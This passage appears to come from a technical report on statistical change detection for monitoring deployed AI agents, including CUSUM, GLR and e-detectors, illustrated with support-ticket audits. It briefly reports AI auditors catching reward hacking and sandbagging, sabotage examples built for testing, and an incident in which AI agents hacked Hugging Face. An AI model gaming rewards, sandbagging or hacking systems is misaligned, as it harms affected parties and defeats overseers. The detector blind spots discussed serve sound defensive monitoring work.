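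OpenTools' news report on these results, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking as about 98% and the range for sandbagging as 71% to 81%. It also gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of flags are real. With a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio corresponds to misbehaviour in about 3.3% of sessions. At Zhang's rate of 2%, there would be 2.5 false alarms per catch.

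The test data are easier than real traffic in some ways. Researchers produced most of the sandbagging examples by telling models to sabotage their tasks, then removing the instruction from the transcript. METR warns that such examples are often obvious, and that the share of bad runs in its dataset doesn't indicate how common bad runs are in practice.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. A change detector needs only that estimate. Suppose a company runs 10,000 coding sessions a day, of which 2% are bad. The auditor in the table flags 686 a day, including 490 good ones, which is a lot to check by hand. If the bad share doubles to 4%, the flag rate rises from 6.9% to 8.7%. A CUSUM detector on the flags, set to average one false alarm every 100 days, would detect this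 rise after about 5,500 sessions, or half a day. The method works only while the auditor's error rates stay the same.

Someone still has to investigate that alarm, which can be expensive. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack carried out by AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript, not counting staff time.

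Using a less expensive check to decide when to run a full audit can reduce the total cost. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested such a check in two simulated multi-agent systems, where it cut average token use by 82% and 86% without losing any detections. The paper proposes further tests on harmless runs that include legitimate sensitive operations. Such runs could trigger more full audits and reduce the saving. If the support company could cut the cost of an investigation by 80%, its best ARL would fall from 3,850 tickets to 770, and it would detect the break about ten tickets sooner.

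### One detector per session or pooled data

A team with many sessions can also add up the evidence from all of them in a single detector. If a break affects every session, *N* sessions provide *N* times as much evidence per turn. If it affects only one, the other sessions dilute the change. With one bad session in 1,000, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 10.02%.

The table compares the two designs for 1,000 sessions. Both have one false alarm per 10,000 turns of the common clock. The figures are approximate and assume that sessions are independent and last long enough.

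| Sessions affected | First alarm with one detector per session | Alarm with pooled data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 105 turns | 41,000 turns |
| 10 | 60 turns | 420 turns |
| 30 | 50 turns | 47 turns |
| 100 | 40 turns | 5 turns |
| 1,000 | 30 turns | 1 turn |

Pooling detects a break faster once the break affects more than about 3% of sessions. The pooled figures are somewhat optimistic, because they apply only if the team has designed the detector for the right number of affected sessions.

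A proxy break usually comes from something the sessions share, such as a product release or an update to the agent, so a support team should start by pooling data across sessions. It can also run a separate detector on each session. Splitting the permitted false alarms equally between the two designs raises both thresholds by only ln 2, which adds about 4.5 turns to the delay in detecting a break that affects a single session.

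The team also has to decide which observations to combine. Pooling by date makes sense for a product change, which affects every conversation on the same date. Other failures, like the shield-gathering agent's, depend on how long a session has lasted. If sessions start at different times, pooling by date would mix early turns with late ones, so these failures would be easier to detect by pooling by turn number.

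Reviewers still need to read transcripts together, even when they pool the numbers. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who see one transcript at a time miss failures that are visible only across several. An example could be a support agent that sends the same fix to hundreds of customers with different complaints, where each conversation looks reasonable but the repetition suggests a problem.

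### Accuracy collapse in 100-turn conversations

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a monitor can detect a loss of accuracy within a single conversation. This failure is not the pursuit of a learned proxy, but it is relevant because the replies still looked normal while the answers became wrong.

In a preliminary study, the user revealed each of 48 maths problems piece by piece. Keeping the model's own earlier replies in the conversation reduced GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's rate fell from 96% to 85%, but this difference could be due to chance.

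For the main study, Şenol built CDR-Stream, a set of 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory procedures and project milestones. Each turn reports events and asks a question, such as how many crates a warehouse now holds. A program computes the correct answer at every turn. Şenol tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B on 30 dialogues each.

Longer conversations might contain harder questions, so Şenol controlled the difficulty, using single-question tests on a 12-level scale to define easy, medium and hard for each model. Two of the five scenarios kept the difficulty constant, at either easy or hard, and Şenol used these unchanged streams to set the alarm thresholds. The other three changed the difficulty at scheduled turns: one in steps at turns 34 and 68, one suddenly at turn 51, and one up at turn 34 and back down at turn 67.

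Every dialogue ran in two versions. In one, the model received the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it received only the new message and a correct summary of the current state.

When the models saw the full history, all three answered about 60% of the questions correctly over the first five turns, but only about 10% from turn 21 onwards. Even when the questions stayed easy, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was only 10% to 14%. With the correct summary, it was 82% to 86% on the same dialogues. The summary removes the earlier replies, shortens the context and corrects mistakes all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes matters.

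Three quality scores that need no correct answer gave little sign of the collapse. The table shows them for GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data for all three:

| Measure | Start of the dialogue | End of the dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency: repeated answers agree | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence: consecutive reasoning steps don't contradict each other | 0.54 | 0.47 |
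| Stability: repeated replies have similar wording | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell only after the model had lost most of its accuracy. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it smoothly and give the same wrong answer every time.

### What the detectors caught

Şenol tested five standard detectors, including CUSUM, mostly on averages over the last 20 turns. Şenol set their thresholds using the constant-difficulty dialogues, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of them. An alarm counted as a detection if it came within 33 turns of a scheduled change.

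With the full history, this procedure failed because accuracy also collapsed in the dialogues meant to define normal behaviour. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold met the 5% target. The other scores detected at most 11% of the changes.

The dialogues with correct summaries were a fairer test because only the scheduled changes remained. Şenol developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them as they were to Llama and Gemma, each with 18 changing dialogues and 12 unchanged ones. CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of the 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A simpler rule on coherence raised alarms in 11 changing and 6 unchanged dialogues for Llama, and in 16 changing and 3 unchanged dialogues for Gemma.

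Part of the problem was that the monitor ignored so many early values that it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol then tried a CUSUM detector on the individual values, using turns 1 to 30 as the reference period. On accuracy, it detected 13 to 15 of the 18 changes in each model, but it also raised false alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 unchanged dialogues. On coherence, it detected only 5 to 8 changes, usually later than it did on accuracy. These results are exploratory because Şenol chose the method after seeing the data. The study also implemented one detector, ADWIN, incorrectly, but correcting the error changed no conclusion.

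### The smallest drop one conversation can reveal

Even with perfect accuracy labels, a short conversation contains limited evidence. Şenol derives a bound for a monitor that averages the last *W* turns of *m* conversations and raises an alarm when the average falls too low. Suppose accuracy drops from *p*₀ to *p*₁ = *p*₀ − δ. Each answer is right or wrong, so the average has a standard deviation of σ/√(*mW*), where σ² = *p*(1 − *p*). The threshold has to be far enough below *p*₀ to limit false alarms, and *p*₁ has to be far enough below the threshold for the monitor to catch the drop. Adding the two distances gives

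δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW),

where α is the false-alarm probability, β is the required detection probability, and *z* converts each probability into a number of standard deviations.

For a normal accuracy of 0.8, a window of 20 turns, α = 5% and β = 80%, the two values of *z* are 1.645 and 0.842. With one conversation, the smallest detectable drop is

(1.645 × 0.40 + 0.842 × 0.50) / √20 ≈ 0.24.

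Pooling six conversations reduces the smallest detectable drop to 0.10, and pooling 18 reduces it to 0.05. This bound falls with the square root of the number of conversations, so halving it takes about four times as many conversations.

These figures apply when the average is checked only once. A monitor that checks after every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the 67 checks from turn 34 to turn 100 raises the bounds to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09.

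In Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors, accuracy had to drop by about 0.5 for a detector on one conversation to have an 80% chance of catching the change within 33 turns. Pooling six conversations reduced the required drop to 0.2, and pooling 18 reduced it to 0.1. The scheduled changes in the real dialogues lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so most were too small for a detector on one conversation to catch reliably. When Şenol pooled the real dialogues in groups of six, CUSUM on accuracy detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma.

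The models are older and much weaker than current ones, which may not show the same collapse. Even the benchmark's hardest questions were too easy for Gemma 4 31B. The bound still applies to current models, because it depends only on the accuracy before and after the change and on the number of labels.

Labels will often be scarce. Şenol had a correct answer for every turn, but a support company that audits 5% of turns gets about one label from a 20-turn window of each conversation. It would need to pool about 120 conversations to get as many labels as six fully labelled ones provide.

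### Verifying a false-alarm rate

A threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms may not achieve it, and checking takes more unchanged data than teams might expect. If the true chance of a false alarm in a stream is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent streams is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which that chance is still at least 5% is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is a 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate after *n* streams without an alarm. With 12 streams, the bound is 22%. A team that sees no false alarms in 12 unchanged conversations therefore can't rule out that one in five would produce one.

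To show that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, you need 59 unchanged streams with no alarms, or 93 with one alarm. To show that it is at most 1%, you need 299 with no alarms. Even a true rate of 5% would mean 50 false alarms in every 1,000 conversations.

Pooling makes the false-alarm rate harder to verify because it leaves fewer samples. Şenol's 12 unchanged dialogues per model became two groups of six. Llama's two groups produced no alarms, which gives an upper bound of 78% on its false-alarm rate, and one of Gemma's two groups produced an alarm. The pooled detector found the changes, but two unchanged groups per model are too few to establish how often it would raise a false alarm. A team that plans to pool six conversations at a time needs 59 unchanged groups, or 354 conversations, to verify a 5% rate.

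The same calculation applies to a single long stream. If false alarms arrive at a steady average rate, confirming an ARL of at least 10,000 observations takes about 30,000 observations with no false alarm. At 50 audits a day, that is 600 days, and the product is likely to change before then.

Simulation is faster, but it tests the detector on artificial data. Simulated tickets with a 10% unsolved rate can confirm that the threshold is right for independent tickets, but they won't show that real unsolved tickets come in clusters. Shuffling old audit labels has the same weakness because it destroys their order. If the company has past audits from periods when the agent was working well, it could replay them in their original order in long blocks, which would preserve the clusters. Comparing the alarm rate with that on shuffled labels would show how much the clusters matter.

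## Detecting a change whose form is unknown

CUSUM needs the post-change distribution to score each observation, but a team rarely knows in advance how badly an agent will do once its proxy breaks. The support team built its detector for a rise in the unsolved rate from 10% to 30%. If a product change raises the rate to only 15%, the detector's running total falls on average, even though the proxy has broken.

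### How a wrong guess slows CUSUM

The detector adds 1.099 for each unsolved ticket and subtracts 0.251 for each solved one. If a share *q* of audited tickets is unsolved, the average change per ticket is

1.099*q* − 0.251(1 − *q*) = 1.350*q* − 0.251.

This is zero at *q* = 18.6%. At 15% it is −0.049, so the total keeps dropping back to zero. The detector eventually raises an alarm, but only when a chance cluster of unsolved tickets carries the total to the threshold. False alarms happen the same way, but less often.

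The wait for such a cluster grows exponentially with the threshold *b*. It is roughly proportional to e^(θb), where θ is the positive solution of

0.15 × 3^θ + 0.85 × 0.778^θ = 1,

or about 0.37. The table gives approximate delays, in audited tickets, for the same threshold as before, 9.21, which guarantees an ARL of 10,000.

| Unsolved rate after the change | Average gain per ticket | Detector built for 30% | Detector built for the true rate |
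| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | −0.089 | 18,000 | 4,400 |
| 15% | −0.049 | 1,800 | 750 |
| 20% | +0.019 | 230 | 210 |
| 30% | +0.154 | 60 | 60 |

At 50 audits a day, the team would detect a rise to 15% after 36 days instead of 15, and a rise to 12% after roughly a year. It would detect a rise to 20% with almost no added delay, so the guess only has to be roughly right.

A bad guess delays detection much more when the limit on false alarms is stricter. If the team raises the guaranteed ARL to a million tickets, the delay in detecting a rise to 15% grows from 1,800 tickets to about 11,000. With the right detector, it would grow from 750 to 1,130.

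### Searching for the rate that fits best

The oldest remedy is to let the data choose the post-change distribution. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) detector tries every possible starting date *k* and every possible new rate *q*, and keeps the combination that best explains the data:

G(t) = max over *k* ≤ *t* of sup over *q* of Σ ln [P_q(xᵢ) / P₀.₁(xᵢ)],

where the sum runs from ticket *k* to ticket *t*, and P_q is the distribution in which a share *q* of tickets is unsolved.

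The best-fitting *q* is the share of tickets unsolved since the starting date, provided it is above 10%. If that share is *q̂* over the last *n* tickets, the score is *n* times the KL divergence between *q̂* and 10%. In the earlier example of twelve tickets, three of the last five were unsolved, so the GLR score for those five is 3.75, compared with 2.79 for the CUSUM detector built for 30%.

Lorden proved that for simple families of distributions, including yes-or-no data, GLR's delay matches that of a detector that knows the new rate, to first order as the ARL grows. But GLR uses the same tickets to choose the rate and to measure the evidence for it, which exaggerates the evidence. For example, four unsolved tickets in a row fit a rate of 100% perfectly and score 4 ln 10, or 9.21. That run alone occurs about once in every 11,000 normal tickets, and many other patterns also reach 9.21. The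 rule that a threshold of ln(ARL) is enough therefore no longer holds, and the team has to find the threshold by simulation or a more careful approximation.

GLR also needs more computing than CUSUM, which updates a single number. GLR generally has to reconsider every possible starting date for the change, so its work per observation grows for as long as it runs. This hardly matters for audits, which produce only 18,250 starting dates a year, but it does matter for a monitor that reads every action of a busy agent. *Sequential change-point detection* describes newer algorithms that reduce the work per observation to roughly the logarithm of the stream's length, but only when a single parameter describes the change.

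### Limiting the search to a window

Window-limited GLR considers only starting dates within the last *w* observations, which puts a ceiling on the work. It keeps the same first-order delay if *w* is at least

ln(ARL) / D_min,

where D_min is the KL divergence for the smallest change the team wants to detect. For a rise to 15%, this means at least 750 tickets. The weakness is that the team again has to guess, this time about the smallest change. If the rate rises to only 12%, a window of 750 tickets contains about 1.6 nats of evidence on average, far below the threshold, and most of the evidence leaves the window before it can add up.

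Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, use the window differently. Their detector estimates the new rate from the last *w* observations and then scores the next one with that estimate:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1)) + ln [P_q̂(xₜ) / P₀.₁(xₜ)],

where *q̂* comes only from observations before xₜ. Separating estimation from scoring has two advantages. The ratio still averages 1 on normal data, because the estimate can't depend on the ticket it is about to score, so a threshold of ln(ARL) guarantees the ARL again. The window can also be much shorter than GLR's, since it takes fewer observations to get a rough estimate of the new rate than to prove that it has changed. The best window grows only with the square root of ln(ARL), and the delay is still optimal to first order.

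A short window works less well for rare yes-or-no events. If the true rate of unsolved tickets is 15%, an estimate from 100 tickets has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, and a window of ten often contains no unsolved ones. The team can restrict the estimated rate to, say, 15% or higher. It can also run several window lengths side by side, which the paper recommends because the best length depends on the unknown change.

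### Spreading the stake over several rates

A mixture detector uses a set of candidate changes chosen before any data are collected. The support team might choose five possible new rates, 12%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and give each a weight of one fifth. It runs a Shiryaev–Roberts detector for each rate and raises an alarm when the weighted average of the five statistics reaches 10,000. Each statistic grows by 1 per normal ticket on average, so their weighted average does too, and the same ARL guarantee holds.

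Not knowing the rate can delay the alarm. If the true rate is 30%, the statistic for 30% can trigger the alarm on its own by reaching 50,000 instead of 10,000. That requires another ln 5, or about 1.6, nats of evidence, which takes about 10 more tickets at 30% and 130 more at 15%.

The mixture loses little speed when the true rate falls between two candidates. At 25%, the detector for 30% gains evidence only 7% more slowly than one built for 25%, and at 17%, the detector for 15% is also about 7% slower than one built for 17%. The range of the candidates matters more than their spacing. At 11%, even the detector for 12% gains almost no evidence per ticket, so the mixture would take a very long time to detect the change.

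### Preparing for the least favourable change

A robust detector is designed for the hardest change to detect among those the team wants to catch. If the team wants to catch any rate of 15% or more, it runs an ordinary CUSUM built for exactly 15%. The CUSUM's total rises on average for any rate above about 12.4%, and it rises faster at higher rates. The 15% rate is called the least favourable law because it tends to produce the lowest scores of any distribution in the post-change family. The worst-case delay over the family is therefore the delay at 15%.

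This needs no more computation than CUSUM and keeps the same ARL guarantee, but it responds slowly to large breaks. The detector built for 15% takes about 110 tickets to catch a rise to 30%, while one built for 30% takes about 60 and one built for 12% takes about 240. Large breaks do the most harm per day, so designing for the smallest break can be a poor choice.

There may also be no least favourable law. One is easy to find when every possible change pushes the scores in the same direction. But if a break could make an agent's messages either longer or shorter, there may be no single hardest case to prepare for.

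Robust detection can help a team decide which data to collect, too. Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, consider an observer with several possible experiments, meaning ways of making an observation. The observer can run only one at a time, each has a limit on how often it may run before the change, and its post-change distribution is unknown. Their method ranks the experiments by the KL divergence of their least favourable laws. With two experiments, it works like this:

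1. Start a running total at zero and use the better experiment while the total stays at zero or above.
2. When the total drops below zero, switch to the cheaper experiment for a limited number of observations.
3. If the total drops further, collect nothing for a limited time and raise the total by a fixed amount at each step.
4. When the total climbs back above zero, or the limit on the cheaper experiment runs out, reset it to zero and return to the better experiment.

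The alarm threshold is still ln(ARL), because time spent below zero can only postpone a false alarm. The limits in steps 2 and 3 keep that time short, so to first order the worst-case delay is the same as if the observer had used the best experiment throughout.

Ranking experiments by their worst case can reverse their true order. In one example, three experiments measure a shift in a noisy average. The true shifts are 2.5, 2.25 and 2 standard deviations, but the observer knows only that they lie between 0.5 and 4.5, 0.75 and 3.75, and 1 and 3, respectively. The method treats the third experiment as the best because its smallest possible shift is the largest of the three, even though its true shift is the smallest. In a simulated run with the change at observation 50, the method used that experiment six times before the change, while a robust CUSUM that used only that experiment ran it 49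 times. Their detection delays were comparable.

For the support team, the better experiment might be an engineer's full test of the product, and the cheaper one a judge model's verdict. The team could rely mostly on the judge in quiet periods and bring in engineers when evidence of a change starts to build up. But the theorem requires every experiment to have a positive KL divergence, and in the worst case the judge flags the new failures no more often than solved tickets, which makes the divergence zero. The team would have to be confident that the judge catches at least some of the new failures. The theorem also assumes continuous likelihood ratios, which yes-or-no labels don't have, so graded audits fit it better.

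### Building an e-detector from bets

All the methods so far start from a formula for the probability of each observation. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) instead starts from bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The team needs to define only what counts as normal, which here means that each audited ticket has at most a 10% chance of being unsolved, whatever happened on earlier tickets.

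**The bet.** Write *x* = 1 for an unsolved ticket and *x* = 0 for a solved one. A bet of size λ multiplies the money staked by

L(x) = 1 + λ(x − 0.1).

With λ = 1, an unsolved ticket multiplies the stake by 1.9 and a solved one by 0.9. At an unsolved rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate, it loses money on average. If the bettor starts with a stake of 1 and reinvests everything, the value of the bet is an e-process, meaning that under every distribution that counts as normal, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the bettor stops, even if they decide when to stop based on the results so far.

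**A fresh bet on every ticket.** A bet that started a year ago will have lost nearly everything by the time the proxy breaks. The team therefore stakes a new unit on each ticket and lets all the old bets run. Suppose four tickets come in as unsolved, unsolved, solved and unsolved:

| Bet started at | After ticket 1 | After ticket 2 | After ticket 3 | After ticket 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
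| Ticket 1 | 1.90 | 3.61 | 3.25 | 6.17 |
| Ticket 2 | | 1.90 | 1.71 | 3.25 |
| Ticket 3 | | | 0.90 | 1.71 |
| Ticket 4 | | | | 1.90 |
| **Sum, M** | **1.90** | **5.51** | **5.86** | **13.03** |

**The sum.** There is no need to store the separate bets, because every bet gets the same multiplier on a given ticket:

M(t) = L(xₜ) × (1 + M(t−1)), with M(0) = 0.

**The alarm.** The team raises an alarm when M reaches the target ARL, here 10,000.

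This controls false alarms for the same reason the Shiryaev–Roberts rule does. The team stakes one unit per ticket, and under normal conditions none of its bets gains money on average. The expected number of tickets before a false alarm is therefore at least the expected value of M at that alarm, which is at least 10,000.

This argument doesn't use the new unsolved rate, and the bet size λ affects only the delay. A bet of λ = 1 gains in the long run whenever the rate is above 14.1%, and it is the best bet size when the rate is 19%. With yes-or-no labels, every bet size matches the likelihood ratio for some rate, so this detector is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule for 19%, and a bet of 2.22 gives the rule for 30%. The betting version makes it easier to see how little the guarantee assumes. As long as the expected value of *x* given the earlier grades is at most 0.1, tickets don't have to be independent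 or equally difficult, and *x* can be a reviewer's grade anywhere from 0 to 1.

Shin and colleagues tried the method on eight seasons of results for the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. Nobody has a good model for the points difference in a game, and its average and spread vary from season to season. The researchers assumed only that the difference is never more than 80 points and that its average before the change is −1 or lower. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James rejoined the team.

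An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a team that doesn't know which bet size to use can divide its stake over several, as with the five rates above. Shin and colleagues give a method for choosing the sizes and weights, and a bound on the delay that covers a range of changes. If the team has no lower limit in mind, it can add smaller bets over time, and the number of bets then grows only with the logarithm of the number of tickets. Using the best-performing bet so far instead of the average, as GLR does, generally invalidates the guarantee.

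The assumption about normal tickets is weaker than independence, but real data can still violate it. Suppose one faulty release produces runs of related tickets, so that the chance of an unsolved ticket is 30% right after another unsolved one and 7.8% otherwise. The overall rate is still 10%, but the bet is favourable after an unsolved ticket, and its expected value grows by about 3% per ticket in the long run. The sum can then reach 10,000 much sooner than guaranteed.

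### How general e-detectors are

In his work on universality, Ramdas answers whether another construction could do better than bets, for teams that want more than a long average time before a false alarm. As stated earlier, the chance of a false alarm in the first *t* observations is at most *t*/γ. This limit also holds when the end of the monitoring period depends on the data, with the period's expected length in place of *t*. Suppose the company uses the audits to help decide when to make its next release, and the wait averages 1,000 tickets. With γ = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm before the release is at most 10%.

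Ramdas proves the converse, that any alarm rule with this property is an e-detector with a threshold. A team that wants the property can therefore search only among e-detectors without missing any rule that has it. The theorem doesn't help with the search, because the e-detector in the proof stays at zero until the rule raises its alarm and then jumps to γ.

Rules that satisfy only the ARL requirement correspond to a larger class, which Ramdas calls weak e-detectors. The average of two weak e-detectors may not be a weak e-detector. This is a serious drawback when the form of the change is unknown, because the main way to prepare for an unknown change is to average over the possible ones.

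### When the normal rate is unknown too

The support team knew that 10% was normal. A team with a new agent may not know what is normal, and it may want to detect a change in either direction. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, drop the division into normal and changed distributions. The data can follow any distribution in the class before the change and any other one after it.

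Their detector runs a separate set of bets against each claim of the form "the rate has been *r* all along", with a new bet at every ticket. It then takes the smallest of the sums:

D(t) = inf over *r* of Σ Mʳ(s, t),

where Mʳ(s, t) is the value at ticket *t* of the bet against *r* that started at ticket *s*. The alarm comes when D reaches the target ARL, which means that no constant rate explains the data any longer. If the rate really is constant, the sum for the true rate is an ordinary e-detector, and D can't be larger than it. The ARL guarantee therefore holds whatever the constant rate is.

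When the team doesn't know the old rate, it also needs the old data to rule out the possibility that the rate never changed. After a change from 10% to 30%, the recent tickets are consistent with a rate that was always 30%, and only the earlier tickets can rule that out. By a rough calculation, 500 tickets from before the change can rule out constant rates above about 17%. The new tickets have to rule out the lower rates, which takes around 170 of them. With 5,000 earlier tickets, it takes about 80 new ones, and if the team knew the old rate, it would take 60. These figures leave out the extra tickets needed because the new rate is also unknown.

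A change that comes too early may never be detectable. Saha and Ramdas prove that if a detector's chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, its chance of ever detecting a change after *T* observations is at most

[T × D(P‖Q) + ln 2] / ln(1/α),

where P is the old distribution and Q the new one. If the unsolved rate goes from 10% to 30% after ten tickets and α is 1%, this comes to 40%, however long the team keeps watching. An agent whose proxy breaks on its first day in deployment could easily fall into this category, which is a good reason to measure the normal rate before release.

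When there is enough data before the change, the delay approaches ln(ARL)/D(Q‖P) as the ARL grows, the same as if both distributions were known. In simulations with an ARL of at least 1,000, the average of a noisy stream rose by one standard deviation after 500 observations. The detector took an average of 17.3 observations to detect the change, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method based on repeated confidence intervals. The formula for known distributions gives 13.8.

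Changes were harder to detect in yes-or-no data. When the rate rose from 30% to 50% and the bettor knew the old rate, the median delay was 153 observations at an ARL of 100,000. When the old rate was unknown, a conservative version of the detector had a median delay of 314, even after about 3,500 observations of normal behaviour. The delay also depends heavily on how much the values vary. With the old average known, a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 took only 27 observations to detect when the new values were always 0.45 or 0.55. Graded audits could therefore give much faster alarms than yes-or-no labels, if reviewers grade consistently.

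Saha and Ramdas also build a version for streams in which the chance of a 1 depends on the previous observation, which covers the clustered tickets on which the simple bet fails. This detector searches over pairs of rates, one for tickets that follow an unsolved ticket and one for the rest, and keeps its ARL guarantee.

The exact versions require a lot of computation because they keep considering every past starting date, so the total work grows with the square of the stream's length. A year of audits takes about 170 million updates for each candidate rate, which is manageable. Monitoring an agent that takes a million actions a day would require 500 billion updates per rate on the first day.

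### What ignorance costs in delay

The table compares methods when the normal rate is known to be 10% and the guaranteed ARL is 10,000 tickets. Delays are approximate and counted in audited tickets.

| Method | Rise to 15% | Rise to 30% | Updates per ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUSUM with the new rate known | 750 | 60 | 1 |
| CUSUM built for 30% | 1,800 | 60 | 1 |
| Robust CUSUM built for 15% | 750 | 110 | 1 |
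| Mixture of five rates | 880 | 70 | 5 |

The mixture looks like the best default for a support team. It is about 17% slower than a detector that knows the new rate, and this percentage shrinks as the ARL grows because the extra 1.6 nats stay fixed. The mixture in Shin and colleagues has a more cautious guarantee. For any new rate between 15% and 50%, the main term of their bound uses about 14.2 nats instead of the usual 9.2, which gives 1,160 tickets for a rise to 15% and 92 for a rise to 30%.

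None of these methods removes the long delay for small breaks, which still calls for more audits or a more informative stream.

The delay results also require stronger assumptions than the false-alarm guarantees. An e-detector keeps its ARL whenever its bets are fair or unfavourable under normal conditions, whatever triggers the change. The delay bounds generally assume that observations after the change are independent and follow one fixed distribution. A break that affects only some customers, or that comes and goes with software releases, could take much longer to detect than the table shows.

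Most of the worked examples monitor a single number, such as a rate, an average or a variance. An agent's transcripts contain far more than that, and nobody can write down their probability before or after a break. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) partly addresses this by using a classifier to build an e-detector for a change to one of a finite list of distributions. It also identifies which distribution the data changed to, which can help to find the cause. A support team could use this method to detect kinds of failure it has already seen, but a newly broken proxy may well cause a failure that isn't on the list.

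## When normal behaviour itself keeps changing

The detectors described so far compare new data with a fixed baseline, and most also treat observations as independent. Data from agents often violate both assumptions. A wrong step early in a task makes later steps more likely to be wrong. The workload varies with the season and each product release. An agent with memory may behave differently after a month than on its first day. Staff may also audit unusual cases more often, so the audited sample changes when their choices change. Xie adds that users adapt to the answers they have already received, so each interaction depends on earlier ones.

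### How clusters cause false alarms

Suppose again that unsolved tickets come in clusters. The overall rate is 10%, but a ticket is more likely to be unsolved if the one before it was. The table shows roughly how this affects the CUSUM detector with a threshold of 9.21, which guarantees an ARL of 10,000 when tickets are independent.

| Chance that a ticket is unsolved right after an unsolved one | Actual ARL in tickets |
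| --- | --- |
| 10% (independent) | 145,000 |
| 30% | 5,500 |
| 50% | 1,100 |

Runs of unsolved tickets can cause false alarms, and clusters make these runs much more common. Raising the threshold also helps less. In the 30% case, a tenfold increase in the ARL adds about 26 tickets to the detection delay, compared with 15 when tickets are independent.

Industrial statisticians know this problem well. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites case studies in which control charts designed for independent data gave seriously misleading results on correlated data. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (Nguyen, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues, 2021) recommends modelling the correlation to avoid extra false alarms.

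### Ways to handle dependence

The simplest remedy is to give each completed task one score, so that dependence between its steps no longer matters. The detector then has to wait for the task to end, and it loses information about where in the task things went wrong. Tasks can still depend on each other if the agent remembers earlier ones.

A second remedy is to score each observation against what is normal given the previous ones. In the 30% case, a ticket normally has a 30% chance of being unsolved after an unsolved ticket and 7.8% after a solved one. Suppose a break raises these to 50% and 21.4%, for an overall rate of 30%. An unsolved ticket then adds 1.01 nats of evidence if it follows a solved ticket but only 0.51 if it follows an unsolved one. The average evidence falls from 0.154 to 0.090 nats per ticket, so the earlier delay of 60 tickets at an ARL of 10,000 was too optimistic for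 clustered tickets and should be about 100.

For numerical scores, the usual method is to predict each value from the previous one and monitor the prediction errors. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) applies this method to data from aluminium smelting. Polunchenko and Raghavan consider a stream in which each value equals a constant, plus λ times the previous value, plus independent noise. If only the constant changes, monitoring the errors is exactly equivalent to monitoring independent data. But correlation still makes a rise in the stream's average harder to detect. With λ = 0.5, a rise of one standard deviation takes about 55 observations to detect at an ARL of 10,000, compared with 18 for independent data.

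Changes in workload need the same approach. In the earlier example, a shift from password problems to device faults doubles the overall unsolved rate to 20%, although the agent solves each type as often as before. A CUSUM detector built to detect a 30% rate would raise an alarm after about 230 tickets. A detector that compares each ticket with the normal rate for its type would have no change to detect.

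A third remedy is block calibration, described earlier, which sets a threshold by replaying long blocks of past data. The blocks have to be longer than the dependence lasts.

### Detecting falling rewards within an episode

Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, combined a model of the dependence with block calibration. They monitored a trained agent that works in episodes, such as repeated attempts to keep a pendulum upright, and no longer learns. In one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, rewards remained correlated for hundreds of steps, and their variance changed throughout the episode.

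Their main test gives each step's reward a weight and raises an alarm if the weighted sum is too low:

s(X) = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X,

where X is the list of rewards, 1 is a list of ones and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the rewards at each pair of steps vary together. If the steps are independent, each weight is 1 divided by that step's variance, so noisy steps count less. Suppose an episode has two independent steps, with variances of 1 and 100, and both rewards fall by the same amount. A test on the plain average needs about 25 times as many episodes to detect the fall. The weighted test is optimal if rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step.

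Greenberg and Mannor set the alarm threshold by resampling whole episodes:

1. Draw episodes at random from the reference data and join them into an artificial run with no change.
2. Apply every test throughout the run and record the strongest evidence of a change.
3. Repeat this many times, and choose the threshold that 5% of the artificial runs cross.

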